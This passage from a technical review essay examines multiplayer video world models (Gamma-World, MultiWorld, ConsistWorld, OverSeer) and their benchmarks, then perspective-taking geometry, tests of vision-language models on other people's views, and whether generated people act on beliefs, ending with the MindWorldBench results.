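*Gamma-World* (Liu, He et al., 2026) changes both the labels and the attention. Learned labels tie a model to a fixed list of players and may lead it to treat player one differently from player two. Gamma-World instead assigns each player a corner of a regular simplex, the shape that generalises the triangle and the tetrahedron. All the corners are equally far apart, with a squared distance of 2V/(V − 1) between any two of V corners. Liu and colleagues trained the model on two players at a time, assigning them random corners of a four-corner simplex, and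 could then run it with four players without further training.

In Gamma-World's attention layers, tokens from different players exchange information only through a few "hub" tokens (eight for each step of compressed video), which collect information from all the players and pass it back. The computation needed for attention therefore grows linearly with the number of players, rather than quadratically as it would with full attention between all of them.

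The hub tokens would be a natural place to store a shared state of the world. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model tracks one, but their only evidence is example videos in which players and objects stay where they should after going out of view. They measure how closely the output resembles real footage, and a video with one player missing can still resemble it very closely.

*MultiWorld* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead generates each camera's video separately, with no attention between videos. A pretrained 3D reconstruction network, left unchanged, combines the current views into one summary of the scene. The model generates each video from that summary and everyone's actions, then uses the last frames to update the summary before the next stretch of video. In terms of the sum above, MultiWorld tries to determine s in advance and then draws each view independently. This should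 work well for walls and furniture, but if a wobbling cup might fall, nothing ensures that the views show the same outcome until the next update.

MultiWorld must also match each command to the right body. If one agent is told to move left and another to move right, an unlabelled list of their commands doesn't specify which agent moves which way. Wu and colleagues label each agent's commands by rotating the vector that encodes them through an angle set by the agent's number.

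Wu and colleagues tested MultiWorld on *It Takes Two*, a two-player video game, and on simulated tasks with two to four robots. They measured agreement between views by reprojection error, which is roughly how far matching points in different views are from where a single 3D scene would put them. In the game, the error was 0.75 for a baseline that treated the views independently and 0.67 for MultiWorld. With robots, the figures were 1.60 and 1.52. Better handling of the commands left the error in the game almost unchanged (0.76), so the modest improvement in geometric consistency there came from the shared summary. Wu and colleagues also show examples of agents disappearing from the baselines' videos, but they don't count how often this happens.

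### Retrieving what another camera saw

Unlike these designs, *ConsistWorld* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) stores old views for later use. The model generates video from several moving cameras in one scene and saves every finished segment with the camera's position and direction. When a camera turns towards a region, the model retrieves the saved segment whose field of view overlaps most with the current one, whichever camera it came from.

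The model also has to decide how much to use what the other cameras are generating at that moment. For each small region of the picture it computes

G = (1 − C) × P,

where C is close to 1 if retrieved or recent video already covers the region, and P is close to 1 if another camera can currently see it. G controls how much information comes from the other cameras. If two cameras look at new ground together, C is 0 and P is 1, so they coordinate fully. If stored video already covers the region, G is 0 and the model ignores the other cameras, whose half-finished frames could otherwise overwrite what it had settled.

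The gate and retrieval both improved the model's score on a measure of visual difference between matching regions, where lower is better. The full model scored 0.105, compared with 0.179 without the gate, 0.343 without retrieval and 0.382 without either.

*ConsistWorld* covers only static scenes, and its tests use cameras that rotate on the spot. The rule would go wrong with people, because the model needs a current view of a moving body more than an old one. Suppose the robot's camera films a person at the fridge and turns away, and the person then walks to the table, where the ceiling camera can see them. When the robot turns back to the fridge, stored video covers that region, so G is 0 and the model draws the person there again. The ceiling camera's video still shows them at the table, so the person appears in two places at once.

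### OverSeer's fixed cameras

OverSeer, which Li and colleagues at Meta and the University of Oxford released on 21 October 2026, generates current views from places where no player is standing. It generates the two players' videos and six more from fixed cameras, all together and with attention between them. At inference, it needs only the players' opening frames, their commands and the six camera positions, with no footage from the fixed cameras.

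It learned to do this from Minecraft episodes the researchers recorded with six real fixed cameras. The cameras were typically about five blocks above the players and pointed steeply down. A given camera had a player in view about half the time, and at least one of the six did 90% of the time.

The fixed views reduce the need for memory. OverSeer attends to only the last 48 frames, or 2.4 seconds. If it had only the players' videos, a partner out of sight for longer than that would appear in none of those frames. With the fixed cameras, the partner is probably still visible in one of their videos. The model has to keep generating that video and then draw the partner in the right place when a player turns round.

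Six extra videos would normally make four times as many tokens. But a fixed camera's picture is mostly the same from one frame to the next, so Li and colleagues trained a second compression network, the δ-VAE, to store only the changes. It works in four steps:

1. It keeps the encoded first frame of each fixed video, z₀, in full.
2. For each later frame zₜ, it measures how far each location has moved from the first frame, ‖zₜ − z₀‖.
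3. It compresses the later frames into a code with half the height, half the width and half the number of time steps.
4. It rebuilds the later frames from z₀ and the code.

The measurements in step 2 are used only in training, to give extra weight to the locations that changed most. This makes the network less likely to use the code for walls and grass, which z₀ already contains. Each fixed camera then needs 108 tokens per frame instead of 864, and all six together add 37.5% to the tokens for the two players' videos.

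To see what the code contained, the researchers decoded the code from one clip with the first frame of a different scene. The moving figure from the original clip appeared in the new scene, which otherwise stayed the same. The transfer was imprecise, and the score for overlap between the figure's position and the correct one peaked at 26.7, presumably out of 100. Still, the code carries a figure's appearance as well as its motion, which is more than was carried by the latent actions that Garrido and colleagues moved between videos, and it carries little of the background. This is some evidence that OverSeer represents moving bodies separately from their surroundings, but the code would represent a burning plank in the same way, so the result doesn't show that OverSeer distinguishes agents from other moving things.

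Li and colleagues built three Minecraft tasks to test whether all this keeps players in existence. In "reunite at start", the players face each other, wander off, and return to exactly where they began. In "reunite far", they walk about 59 blocks each by separate routes and meet somewhere new. In "dynamic event", they see an event such as a fire begin, then leave and come back to see what became of it. The table gives the percentage of episodes that each model got right.

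| Model | Reunite at start | Reunite far | Dynamic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solaris | 0.0 | 6.2 | 12.5 |
| Gamma-World | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| OverSeer without fixed cameras | 25.0 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
| OverSeer | 60.2 | 37.9 | 40.5 |

OverSeer's 38–60% is more fairly compared with the third row, OverSeer without its fixed cameras, than with the earlier models' 0–12.5%. The version without cameras already beats both earlier models, probably because of its different base model and training data (which include episodes of players reuniting). The cameras add about 35 points on the first task and about 20 on each of the others. In the shooting game Doom, where eight fixed cameras cover the corridors more thoroughly, the cameras raised the two reunion scores from 12% to 62% and from 0% to 67%.

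In the reunion tasks, a vision-language model classifies whether another player is visible in each player's view at four moments, and all eight answers must be right. If the answers were independent, a score of 60% would mean about 94% of them were right, and a score of 25% would mean about 84%, so a low score doesn't mean that the partner is nearly always missing. However, any player-shaped figure counts as the partner, even if it is standing in the wrong spot. A world model could also pass the last check of "reunite at start" by reproducing the opening frame, which it received as input. "Reunite far" is the better test of whether a body persisted, because the partner has to appear somewhere neither player has seen before.

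The dynamic events include a creeper, a hostile creature that explodes and leaves a crater. It is the only agent in these three tasks that nobody controls, so the model has to predict its behavior without any commands. Li and colleagues pool its results with those for growing crops and burning planks.

The older Solaris tests, also run on all three models, help show whether being watched matters. OverSeer passed grounding 91.7% of the time and memory 87.5%, Solaris 66.7% and 20.8%, and Gamma-World 62.5% and 16.7%. If the two players succeeded independently, the memory scores would be about 84%, 44% and 39%. OverSeer's score is close to that, but the other two are well below it, so Solaris and Gamma-World seem to lose players more often when neither player is looking at the other. OverSeer did worse than Solaris at ordinary movement (59.1% against 68.8%), where the fixed cameras don't help.

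These results also show that image quality is a poor guide to success on these tasks. Solaris got no episodes right on "reunite at start", although its FID score was close to OverSeer's (17.06 against 13.99). FID is a standard measure of how far generated frames differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Li and colleagues found that Solaris often left out the partner or showed intact ground where there should have been craters, in frames that otherwise looked like ordinary Minecraft.

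### Four cases from MultiWorldBench

*MultiWorldBench* tests a wider range of abilities, ten in all, with 495 Minecraft cases. Xu, Zhang and colleagues ran Solaris, its single-player variant and Gamma-World on these cases, and also scored recordings from the real game engine for reference. They did not test OverSeer. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Capability | Game engine | Solaris | Gamma-World | Single-player Solaris |
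|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control isolation | 93.89 | 40.79 | 48.35 | 41.01 |
| Coordination fairness | 96.20 | 40.07 | 65.76 | 42.55 |
| Cross-view motion | 100.00 | 75.00 | 44.40 | 0.00 |
| State synchronization | 86.67 | 32.50 | 36.67 | 8.33 |
| State persistence | 86.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 6.00 |
| Structural consistency | 89.33 | 0.00 | 1.33 | 0.00 |
| Spatial reasoning | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
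| Simultaneous placement | 83.33 | 16.67 | 3.33 | 0.00 |
| Style after revisit | 81.52 | 1.77 | 6.07 | 2.74 |
| Identity after revisit | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 91.69 | 20.88 | 21.39 | 10.06 |

The game engine keeps a single world state by construction, so any points it loses are probably due to the scoring. The half-point gap between Gamma-World and Solaris is too small to matter, especially as they lead on different capabilities, and the individual cases are more informative.

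**Control isolation** measures whether one player's commands affect another player's view. In one case, Alpha moves and Bravo receives no command. Bravo's view should stay still, but it shifted in all three generated versions, least in Gamma-World's. For scoring, one player repeats the same command while the other's command varies, and the benchmark estimates the first player's camera path each time. The error e is the average distance between that path and a reference path, divided by the reference path's length. The score is 100 × (1 − e) for the worst comparison in the case, or zero if e exceeds 1. If a player who should walk four blocks strays by an average of one block in the worst comparison, the score is 75.

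Solaris scored 40.79 and its single-player variant 41.01. If the variant does generate each video independently, Alpha's commands cannot affect Bravo's view, so the variant's errors must have another cause. Most likely, it responds inconsistently to the same command. The benchmark screens out the least repeatable cases but does not subtract the remaining variation from the score. A score near 40 could therefore reflect inconsistent responses as much as one player's commands affecting the other's view. Human judges compared pairs of videos on each capability, and they agreed with the automatic ranking less on this one than on any other.

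**Cross-view motion** is the capability most directly about another player's body. Alpha and Bravo face each other, and Bravo steps to its left while Alpha stands still. Each player should then move to the right in the other's view. A case passes only if both views are correct. Solaris passed 75% of cases, Gamma-World 44.4% and the single-player variant none. This is good evidence that the multiplayer models, particularly Solaris, use one player's commands to move that player's body in the other's video, at least while the body is in view.

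**State persistence** tests whether a change made by one player is still there when another player looks. For example, Bravo destroys a gold block at the centre of a marked cross while Alpha is facing away, and Alpha then turns back. The block should be gone from both views. Out of 50 cases, Gamma-World passed four (8%), the single-player variant of Solaris three (6%) and multiplayer Solaris one (2%). The two-case difference between the Solaris variants could easily be luck, so it is weak evidence that Solaris does worse with information from both players.

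If the variant receives no information about the other player's actions, its three passes must be accidental and can serve as a baseline. The variant might, for instance, lose a block that the other player happened to have destroyed. Gamma-World's four passes barely exceed that baseline, so there is no good evidence here that any of the three models remembers a change.

This doesn't show that the models failed to retain the change, however. Xu, Zhang and colleagues point out that in some cases the model never made the requested change, or the camera didn't turn far enough for the target to leave view. The share of changes that persist, counting only those the model made, would be more informative. A model that made the change in 20 of 50 cases and kept it in four would score 8 on this benchmark, but its persistence rate would be 20%.

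The same problem is worse for spatial reasoning, where all three models scored zero. In these cases, Bravo can see a building, but an obstacle blocks Alpha's view of it. Alpha has to remove the obstacle, and the model has to reveal the same building that the real game would show. The benchmark compares the building's size and angle with the correct ones only if both steps succeed. The models almost never got that far, since Gamma-World passed only one of the same 75 cases on structural consistency, which tests whether the right building appeared in both views, and the other two models passed none. The zeros show that the models fail at the whole sequence, but a model with excellent spatial reasoning would also score zero if it couldn't remove a block.

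**Revisit** cases test memory across players as well as across time. Alpha sees a building and turns away. The building stays out of both players' views for 70 frames, or 3.5 seconds, and then Bravo turns towards it. None of the three models showed a recognisably identical building in any of the 20 cases. Gamma-World kept slightly more of the original colours, with a style score of 6.07. Solaris could hardly have succeeded, because the frames showing the building had left its 24-frame window long before Bravo looked, and the only remaining record was whatever Alpha's opening frame contained.

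## What another person can see

A world model that keeps track of the person behind the fridge door still has to predict whether they will step back from the hot pan, which depends partly on whether they can see it. Psychologists call this kind of inference visual perspective taking and divide it into two levels. Level 1 is working out whether another person can see something, and Level 2 is working out how it looks from where they stand. The kitchen robot needs Level 1 to predict that the person won't notice the pan. It needs Level 2 if they ask for "the pan on the left", because their left may be the robot's right.

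*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises human studies in which children manage Level 1 earlier than Level 2. Adults make Level 1 judgements quickly, apparently by a simple line-of-sight calculation. Level 2 takes them more effort because they have to suppress their own view and mentally rotate the scene, and they take longer the more the other person's facing direction differs from their own.

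### The geometry of each level

Level 1 needs the position of the person's eyes, e, the direction of their gaze, g (a vector of length 1), the angle α that they can see to either side, and the positions of any obstacles. They can see a target at p if

g · (p − e) / ‖p − e‖ ≥ cos α,

which means that the target lies within α of their gaze, and if no opaque obstacle crosses the straight line from e to p. (These conditions determine what a person could see. They may still not notice it.)

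Level 2 needs a change of coordinates. On a floor plan, a person facing g = (g₁, g₂) has their right-hand side in the direction r = (g₂, −g₁). From where they stand, the target is at

(r · (p − e), g · (p − e)),

where the first number is its distance to their right and the second its distance ahead.

Suppose the robot's camera is at (0, 0), facing up the plan, with distances in metres. The pan is at (−0.5, 1), half a metre to the robot's left and a metre ahead. The person's eyes are at (0.5, 3), facing down the plan towards the robot, so g = (0, −1). The open fridge door runs from (−0.4, 2) to (0.4, 2).

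Then p − e = (−1, −2), which has a length of about 2.24, and g · (p − e) = 2. Dividing 2 by this length gives about 0.89, the cosine of about 27°. If the person can see 60° to each side, the pan is within their field of view. But the line from their eyes to the pan passes through (0, 2), the middle of the door, so they can't see the pan.

With a glass door, the person could see the pan. The second formula puts it at (1, 2), a metre to their right and two metres ahead, although it is on the robot's left. If the person turns to face the left edge of the plan, so that g = (−1, 0), the pan is two metres to their left and one metre ahead. It is then about 63° from their gaze, just out of view. Swapping the robot's left and right, which gave the correct side while the two faced each other, now gives the wrong side.

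The door also hides the person's head from the robot, since the line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 3) crosses it. So the robot's model has to estimate e and g from earlier frames, or from any part of the body still in view.

### Drawing a view and predicting a reaction

Drawing the scene from a given camera position, as Atlas does, is a different ability from using a person's line of sight to predict what they will do. The second requires the model to infer what the person can see, without being prompted, and to base its prediction of their movement on that.

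Drawing the person's view means estimating p(o | s, c), where o is the image that a camera at position c would record if the world were in state s. Predicting the person's reaction means estimating p(a | v(s)), where a is their action and v(s) is the part of the world they can see. A network could have either ability without the other. For example, whether someone steps back from a pan depends mostly on whether they can see it, so a network could predict this without being able to draw their view. Most research on viewpoints in video models concerns drawing.

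### Cross-View World Models

In *Cross-View World Models*, Sharma, Hogervorst and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict from one camera's footage what another camera will record. They used 4,186 one-minute episodes of Aimlabs, a game for practising aim in first-person shooters. Each episode was recorded from four viewpoints at once: the player's eyes, a fixed overhead map, a camera over the player's shoulder, and a camera facing the player. On the map, a red triangle marks the player's position and heading.

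Each training example works as follows:

1. The procedure picks an input view i and an output view j at random.
2. The model receives four successive frames from view i, covering 0.8 seconds, together with the player's movement and change of heading, a = (Δx, Δy, Δφ), a time gap k, and a label for view j.
3. It predicts the frame that camera j records k steps later (or earlier, since k can be negative).
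4. Training adjusts the model to bring this prediction closer to the real frame.

The model therefore estimates

p(oʲₜ₊ₖ | oⁱₜ₋₃, …, oⁱₜ, a, k, j).

When i and j are the same view, the next frame often looks like the last one shifted slightly, so the model can do well by moving pixels. That fails when the input is the player's own view and the output is the map, because the two images share almost nothing. The model has to identify the player's position and direction, apply the movement, and draw the triangle in the new place. It also has to convert between scales, since a turn that shifts the whole scene in the player's view only rotates a small triangle on the map. Models that receive every view as input, such as Solaris, have an easier task in this respect.

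Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model must learn the environment's 3D structure. Their experiments support a weaker claim, because they trained and tested the model on the same fixed environments. It could have memorised the view from each spot in each direction, which is spatial knowledge but wouldn't help in a new environment. When the model starts from the map, which doesn't show the sky, it draws varying skies. Sharma and colleagues take this as evidence against memorised pairs of inputs and outputs, but a model that had memorised the arena and added a random sky would produce the same result.

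They trained three models with the same amount of computation: one on the player's own view only, one on that view and the map, and one on all four. To test whether a model could locate the player, they measured how far the predicted triangle on the map was from the true one, four seconds ahead, in 1,257 test cases. The triangle is about 17 pixels long and the images are 224 pixels wide.

| Model | Input view | Median error (pixels) | Within 5 pixels |
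|---|---|---|---|
| Two views | Own eyes | 2.0 | 93.3% |
| Two views | Map | 1.7 | 96.7% |
| Four views | Own eyes | 2.9 | 77.9% |
| Four views | Map | 2.6 | 81.8% |
| Four views | Over the shoulder | 3.7 | 64.4% |
| Four views | Facing the player | 3.8 | 62.7% |

The two-view model located the player almost as well from the player's own view as from the map. Sharma and colleagues don't report a comparable figure for the player's heading, which they found too noisy to measure on such a small marker. This is a significant gap for perspective taking because the Level 1 calculation requires g as well as e.

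The model can also do the reverse, starting from the triangle on the map and drawing what the player would see. This is harder because a slight rotation of the triangle changes the whole picture, but the examples look convincing. Training on the map also helped with ordinary prediction. Only a quarter of the two-view model's training examples went from the player's view to the same view, yet on one measure of visual similarity it matched the model trained only on such examples. The four-view model did somewhat worse. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the two extra cameras, which add little information. The camera facing the player, for example, often shows mostly floor.

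All four views follow the same player, the controlled agent, so the experiments establish a link between where that agent is and what it sees. To help with the person at the fridge, a model would need to make the same link for someone whose movements it doesn't receive, and then use the result to predict their behavior. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether their approach could be a basis for that.

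### Generating a person's own view from outside footage

Other systems do generate the view of a person who is on camera. *Ego-Forge* (Mahdi, Van Gool and Paudel, 2026) defines the task as turning outside footage of a person, plus the path of their head, into a video of what they see. Engineers want this partly because most video shows people from outside, while robots and egocentric world models need first-person training data. *EgoExo-WM* (2026) converts footage to provide such data.

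The head's path includes the position of the eyes and the direction the head is pointing, so these systems receive e and, roughly, g as inputs and don't have to infer where the person is looking. *EgoX* (2025), which generates the person's view from a single outside video, leaves estimating the head's position to future work.

*Grounded-Exo2Ego* (Wang, Stengel and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a single video. The system estimates the depth of each pixel, builds a rough 3D model of the scene, and renders it from the position of the person's head. This render is full of holes and stretched surfaces, so a video model repairs it using labels that identify which object belongs in each region. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on Ego-Exo4D, a dataset of people filmed from outside while wearing head cameras, so the output can be compared with real first-person video. In places the model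 had not trained on, the centres of objects were off by about 5% of the picture's width, compared with 31% for EgoX. The overlap between generated and real objects, where 1 is perfect, was 0.41, compared with 0.09 for EgoX. About 70% of the gain in overlap came from a newer base model, more data and better-aligned head positions in training, judging by Wang and colleagues' own reconstruction of EgoX with those changes.

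*StreamEgo* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) divides the person's view into three regions and scores each differently. Where the outside camera sees the same things as the person, the pixels are compared with the real video. Around the hands, the score is based on how many joints are close to the right place. The parts that the outside camera can't see are scored only on whether the picture is plausible, which is reasonable because the footage often doesn't contain the right answer. In an example from Ego-Forge, a person turns away from a mirror and back again, and the system draws a reflection that the outside camera never recorded. In the kitchen, a system like this could draw a convincing fridge shelf without any evidence of what is on it.

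StreamEgo also includes a test in which the system must estimate the head's path itself. In unfamiliar places, its estimates were off by an average of 54.5 centimetres and 22.7°. The share of hand joints close to the right place fell from 37% with the true head path to 24% with the estimated one, and the overlap between objects fell from 0.43 to 0.29.

Errors of that size affect a picture more than a Level 1 judgement. In the worked example, the person could see the pan past the door only if their eyes were more than 80 centimetres further to one side. A model that locates heads only roughly could therefore still predict many reactions correctly, although narrower obstacles would leave less room for error.

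These systems are weak evidence that a network represents anyone's viewpoint, because much of the geometry is computed outside the network. Conventional software places the scene in 3D and changes the coordinates, and the network fills in what is missing. When Xu and colleagues removed the rendered 3D scene from StreamEgo's inputs, the overlap between objects dropped from 0.46 to 0.13. Ego-Forge is a more interesting case because Mahdi and colleagues say it learns the correspondence between views implicitly, with only light guidance from depth. But it is still given the path of the head, and it still only generates images.

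### Questions about other people's views

Tests on vision-language models come closer to measuring whether a model can predict reactions, since some require it to choose an action based on what someone else can see. These models answer questions about pictures and don't simulate environments, so the results apply only partly to world models. A video model might have learned from footage how people behave around obstacles without being able to answer a question about it. The results apply more directly where a language model steers the simulation, as Gemini does in Genie 4.

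Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Recognition*, photographed a LEGO figure with one object in 144 arrangements and asked nine models about the photographs. The Level 1 question was whether the figure could see the object. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time, and the other eight scored between 39% and 59%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3 Sonnet lost marks for 39 answers stating that a toy can't really see. The Level 2 question was where the object was from the figure's perspective. GPT-4o scored 59%, and no other model scored above 40%.

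The models often misread which way the figure was facing, so Góral and colleagues repeated the Level 1 question and told them the direction. Scores improved only slightly, even though most of the models could already identify where the object was relative to the figure. The models still often failed to combine the two facts. No obstacle ever stood between the figure and the object, so this version of Level 1 depends on facing direction alone.

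Prunty and colleagues tested four OpenAI models more thoroughly. Each image in their first task shows, from above, a person in a room with a symbol such as a 6 or a 9 on the floor, and the direction the person faces varies between images. On a yes-or-no question about whether the person could see the symbol, o4-mini scored 98–99% when the person faced nearly the same way as the viewer or nearly the opposite way, but only 81–83% in between. The hardest Level 2 question asked which symbol the person saw on their left or right. On this question, o3 scored 77% when the two directions were within 45° of each other and 27% when they were 90–135° apart.

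On several Level 2 questions, the reasoning models did well at 0°, badly at intermediate angles, and better again at 180°. People also find Level 2 harder as the angle grows, but they don't find it easier again at 180°. Prunty and colleagues suspect that the models swap left and right, or turn a 6 into a 9, whenever the person faces them. As in the worked example, this gives the right answer only when the two directions are opposite.

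Their second task does include obstacles. A "director" stands on the far side of a set of shelves and asks for an object, and some compartments have opaque backs that hide their contents from him. If he asks for the smallest star, the model should ignore any smaller star that only it can see. When the director described an object by its position, o3 chose correctly 97% of the time if no hidden object competed with it and 37% of the time if one did. For o4-mini, accuracy fell from 66% to 17%. The prompt specified which compartments he couldn't see into, but the models often failed to use this information. A version that replaced the image with text produced a similar pattern, so misreading the image isn't the main explanation.

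All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores shouldn't be taken as the scores of current models. Their errors are more useful, because they show which shortcuts a test for any model should rule out.

Lee, Je and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective-Aware Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Mental Imagery Simulation*, propose a remedy that needs no retraining. A vision-language model lists the objects relevant to the question, and other software estimates their positions and orientations in 3D. The system then changes the coordinates so that the person is at the origin, facing forwards, and draws each object as a coloured cube seen from that position. It asks the model about this new picture, for example whether the red box is to the left of the blue one. The model can answer from the viewpoint of the picture it is given, without having to take another perspective.

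The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-VL alone, the same model with the cubes, and a baseline that instead generates a realistic picture from the person's position.

| Question | Model alone | With coloured cubes | With a realistic new view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right, simple scenes | 43 | 90 | 32 |
| Visible or not, simple scenes | 51 | 90 | 39 |
| Left or right, photographs | 35 | 73 | 28 |
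| Visible or not, photographs | 45 | 67 | 22 |

The realistic pictures made the answers worse than no help did. For the photographs, Lee and colleagues attribute this to noise and invented detail. Cubes were enough because these questions depend on position and direction, and hardly at all on appearance. So a world model could represent someone's view well enough to predict their behavior, even if it drew that view poorly. But the cubes wouldn't necessarily help in the kitchen. The visibility questions about photographs were originally about whether something was in front of or behind a person, and the 3D scene includes only objects that the model lists as relevant. If the model left out the fridge door, the pan would appear in plain view.

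### The blocked-view test

Giving the fridge a glass door was one way to detect a model that fails to account for what people can see. The proposal below extends this into a full test for video world models, using the geometry of the worked example.

The starting clip shows the kitchen from a high corner. A person stands facing a panel, and the robot approaches from the other side with the hot pan. The panel is clear in one version and opaque in the other, with the same size and position in both. A clear panel is a better comparison than no panel, because removing the panel would also let the pan reach the person. The robot receives identical commands in both versions, and the model generates 100 rollouts of each. The researcher covers the panel in the footage so that raters don't know which version they are watching. The raters then count how often the person steps back or looks towards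 the pan within two seconds.

The person's head points the same way in both versions, and the camera can see the pan in both. A model that relies on head direction, on how close the pan is, or on what the camera sees would therefore generate the same reactions for each panel. Further versions deal with other shortcuts:

| Version | Can the person see the pan? | What the wrong behavior would suggest |
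|---|---|---|
| Clear panel in between | Yes | The model rarely generates reactions to pans |
| Solid panel in between | No | It relies on head direction, distance or the camera's view |
| Clear panel moved aside | Yes | It rarely generates reactions to pans |
| Solid panel moved aside | Yes | It associates solid panels with people staying put |
| Clear panel in between, person facing away | No | It ignores head direction |
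| Solid panel, window at 1.3 metres | Yes | It ignores windows |
| Solid panel, same window at 0.7 metres | No | It treats any window as a view of the pan |

The same geometry sets the window heights. If the person's eyes are 1.6 metres above the floor, the pan is at 1 metre and the panel is halfway between them, the line of sight crosses the panel at 1.3 metres. Through a small window 60 centimetres lower, the person would see only the floor. The two windowed panels are made of the same material and differ only in window height, so they are the hardest pair to get right by association.

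The first four versions combine in the same way as those of the mirror test:

B = [p(clear, between) − p(solid, between)] − [p(clear, aside) − p(solid, aside)],

where p is the proportion of rollouts with a reaction. The second bracket removes any effect of the panel's appearance. If the proportions were 55%, 15%, 60% and 55%, B would be 35 percentage points. With 100 rollouts of each version, its standard error would be about 9 points, so 35 would be convincing, but detecting an effect of 10 points would take several hundred rollouts of each.

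The researcher should also check the rollouts before counting reactions. If a solid panel turns clear halfway through, or the pan disappears, the person's behavior isn't evidence about their line of sight. The researcher should exclude such rollouts and report how many there were, since a model hasn't really been tested if most of its rollouts have these errors. The test should also cover quite different scenes, such as a child behind a parked van or a worker behind a stack of pallets, in case the model has learned something specific to kitchens.

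Finally, the person must have had no earlier chance to see the pan, because they might react to what they remember.

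## Whether generated people act on what they believe and want

Two people behind the solid panel may react differently to the hot pan even though neither can see it, because one watched the robot pick it up and the other thinks it is still on the stove. A model that tracked only what people can currently see would generate the same behavior for both.

Engineers train video models to predict video, so training favors representing people's beliefs only if doing so improves the predictions.

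### How many bits a belief is worth

Suppose the training data include 100 clips in which a person goes to fetch a cup that someone has just moved from a cupboard to a table. In 98 of them, the person knows about the move and goes to the table. In the other two, the person doesn't know about it and goes to the cupboard. A model that doesn't track beliefs can't distinguish the two cases. If it is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things happen, it gives the table a probability of 98% and the cupboard 2% in every clip.

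A prediction costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The cost is about 0.029 bits in each of the 98 clips and 5.64 bits in each of the other two. The average is

0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.64 ≈ 0.14 bits per clip.

A model that tracked beliefs perfectly would have zero prediction loss on this choice, so it could gain at most 0.14 bits per clip. By comparison, five seconds of video streamed at 2 megabits per second take up 10 million bits. Slightly better prediction of the leaves moving outside the kitchen window would probably reduce the loss by more than 0.14 bits.

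(The comparison is rough, because many models minimise some other measure of error. A latent predictor trained on squared error, for example, would do best to predict the average of the two outcomes. This costs it 0.98 × 0.02, or about 2%, of the squared distance between them.)

In *Embodied AI Agents*, a paper from Meta, Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that models that predict the next pixel or word include too much detail and miss the information that planning needs. A latent predictor can leave out details such as leaves, so people's beliefs might account for a larger share of its error, but the gain from tracking those beliefs would still be small.

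The gain is small because people's beliefs about their surroundings are usually true, so a model in which everyone acts on the facts will be right nearly always. Goals matter more often. If a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and each is in a different cupboard, ignoring the goal raises the model's loss by a full bit per clip, about seven times as much as ignoring beliefs does in the example above. Models might therefore learn to use people's goals well before they learn to use false beliefs, if the video contains clues to the goals.

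A model could still learn about beliefs. Wrong predictions on the two unusual clips add a lot to its training loss, and a large model that sees enough clips like them could learn what they have in common. But the clips would have to show how the belief arose. If a clip starts after the cup has moved, it may contain nothing to distinguish a person who saw the move from one who didn't, and in that case tracking beliefs wouldn't improve the model's predictions.

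### Turning a stated belief into an action

*MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether 11 video models generate people who act on their mental states. Each model receives a starting image that shows the facts and a text prompt that describes what a person believes, wants or notices, without any action words. In one example, a man believes that an object is in a box when it is somewhere else, so the correct video shows him opening the empty box. Because the prompt doesn't include a verb such as "opens", the model can't simply match the verb to footage of people opening things.

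Li and colleagues describe the task as a chain from mental state to intention, from intention to action, and from action to video. Written out in full, it is

p(V | W, M) = Σ p(V | W, A) p(A | I) p(I | M),

where W is the scene in the image, M is the stated mental state, V is the video, and the sum runs over all possible intentions I and actions A. The model receives W and M, and must work out I and A for itself.

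The test has 744 prompts, two for each of 372 images. Each pair is counterfactual, for instance with a true belief in one prompt and a false belief in the other. Each prompt comes with two candidate actions, which the video model doesn't receive. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges which of them the video shows, if either. Intention accuracy is the percentage of videos in which the person does what their mental state implies. A separate score measures whether the scene still fits the facts afterwards. For example, the object shouldn't appear in the box just because the man expected it there. On 100 videos, Gemini's judgments matched those of the majority of ten human experts 92% of the time on intention accuracy and 89% on the state of the scene.

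| Model | Visual quality (1–5) | Common sense (1–5) | Intention accuracy (%) | Scene fits the facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Kling V3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 47.2 | 66.3 |
| Wan 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 39.0 | 59.9 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 4.3 | 4.3 | 29.3 | 52.9 |
| Wan 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 28.7 | 54.0 |
| CogVideoX | 3.9 | 4.0 | 27.7 | 54.2 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 23.0 | 68.3 |
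| LongCat-Video | 4.4 | 4.6 | 22.2 | 65.1 |
| Gen-4 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 18.6 | 49.4 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 13.0 | 32.5 |
| LTX-2.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 11.9 | 58.7 |

The models differ much more in intention accuracy than in visual quality. Veo 3.1 has the highest intention accuracy but ties for the lowest score in visual quality.

The two prompts in a pair presumably call for different actions, so a model could ignore the mental state, always have the man open the box, and still be right half the time. Even Veo's 59.5% is not far above that. The other models score below 50%, partly because many of their videos show neither candidate action. Li and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from such a video whether the model inferred the right intention but failed to render the action.

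The pairs should give better evidence because a model that always generates the same action never gets both prompts right. A model that picks between the two actions at random gets both right 25% of the time. Veo got both right in 54.2% of pairs, Wan 2.6 in 51.1%, Kling in 50.0% and LTX-2.3 in 8.3%. The best three models therefore appear to respond to the mental state in the prompt.

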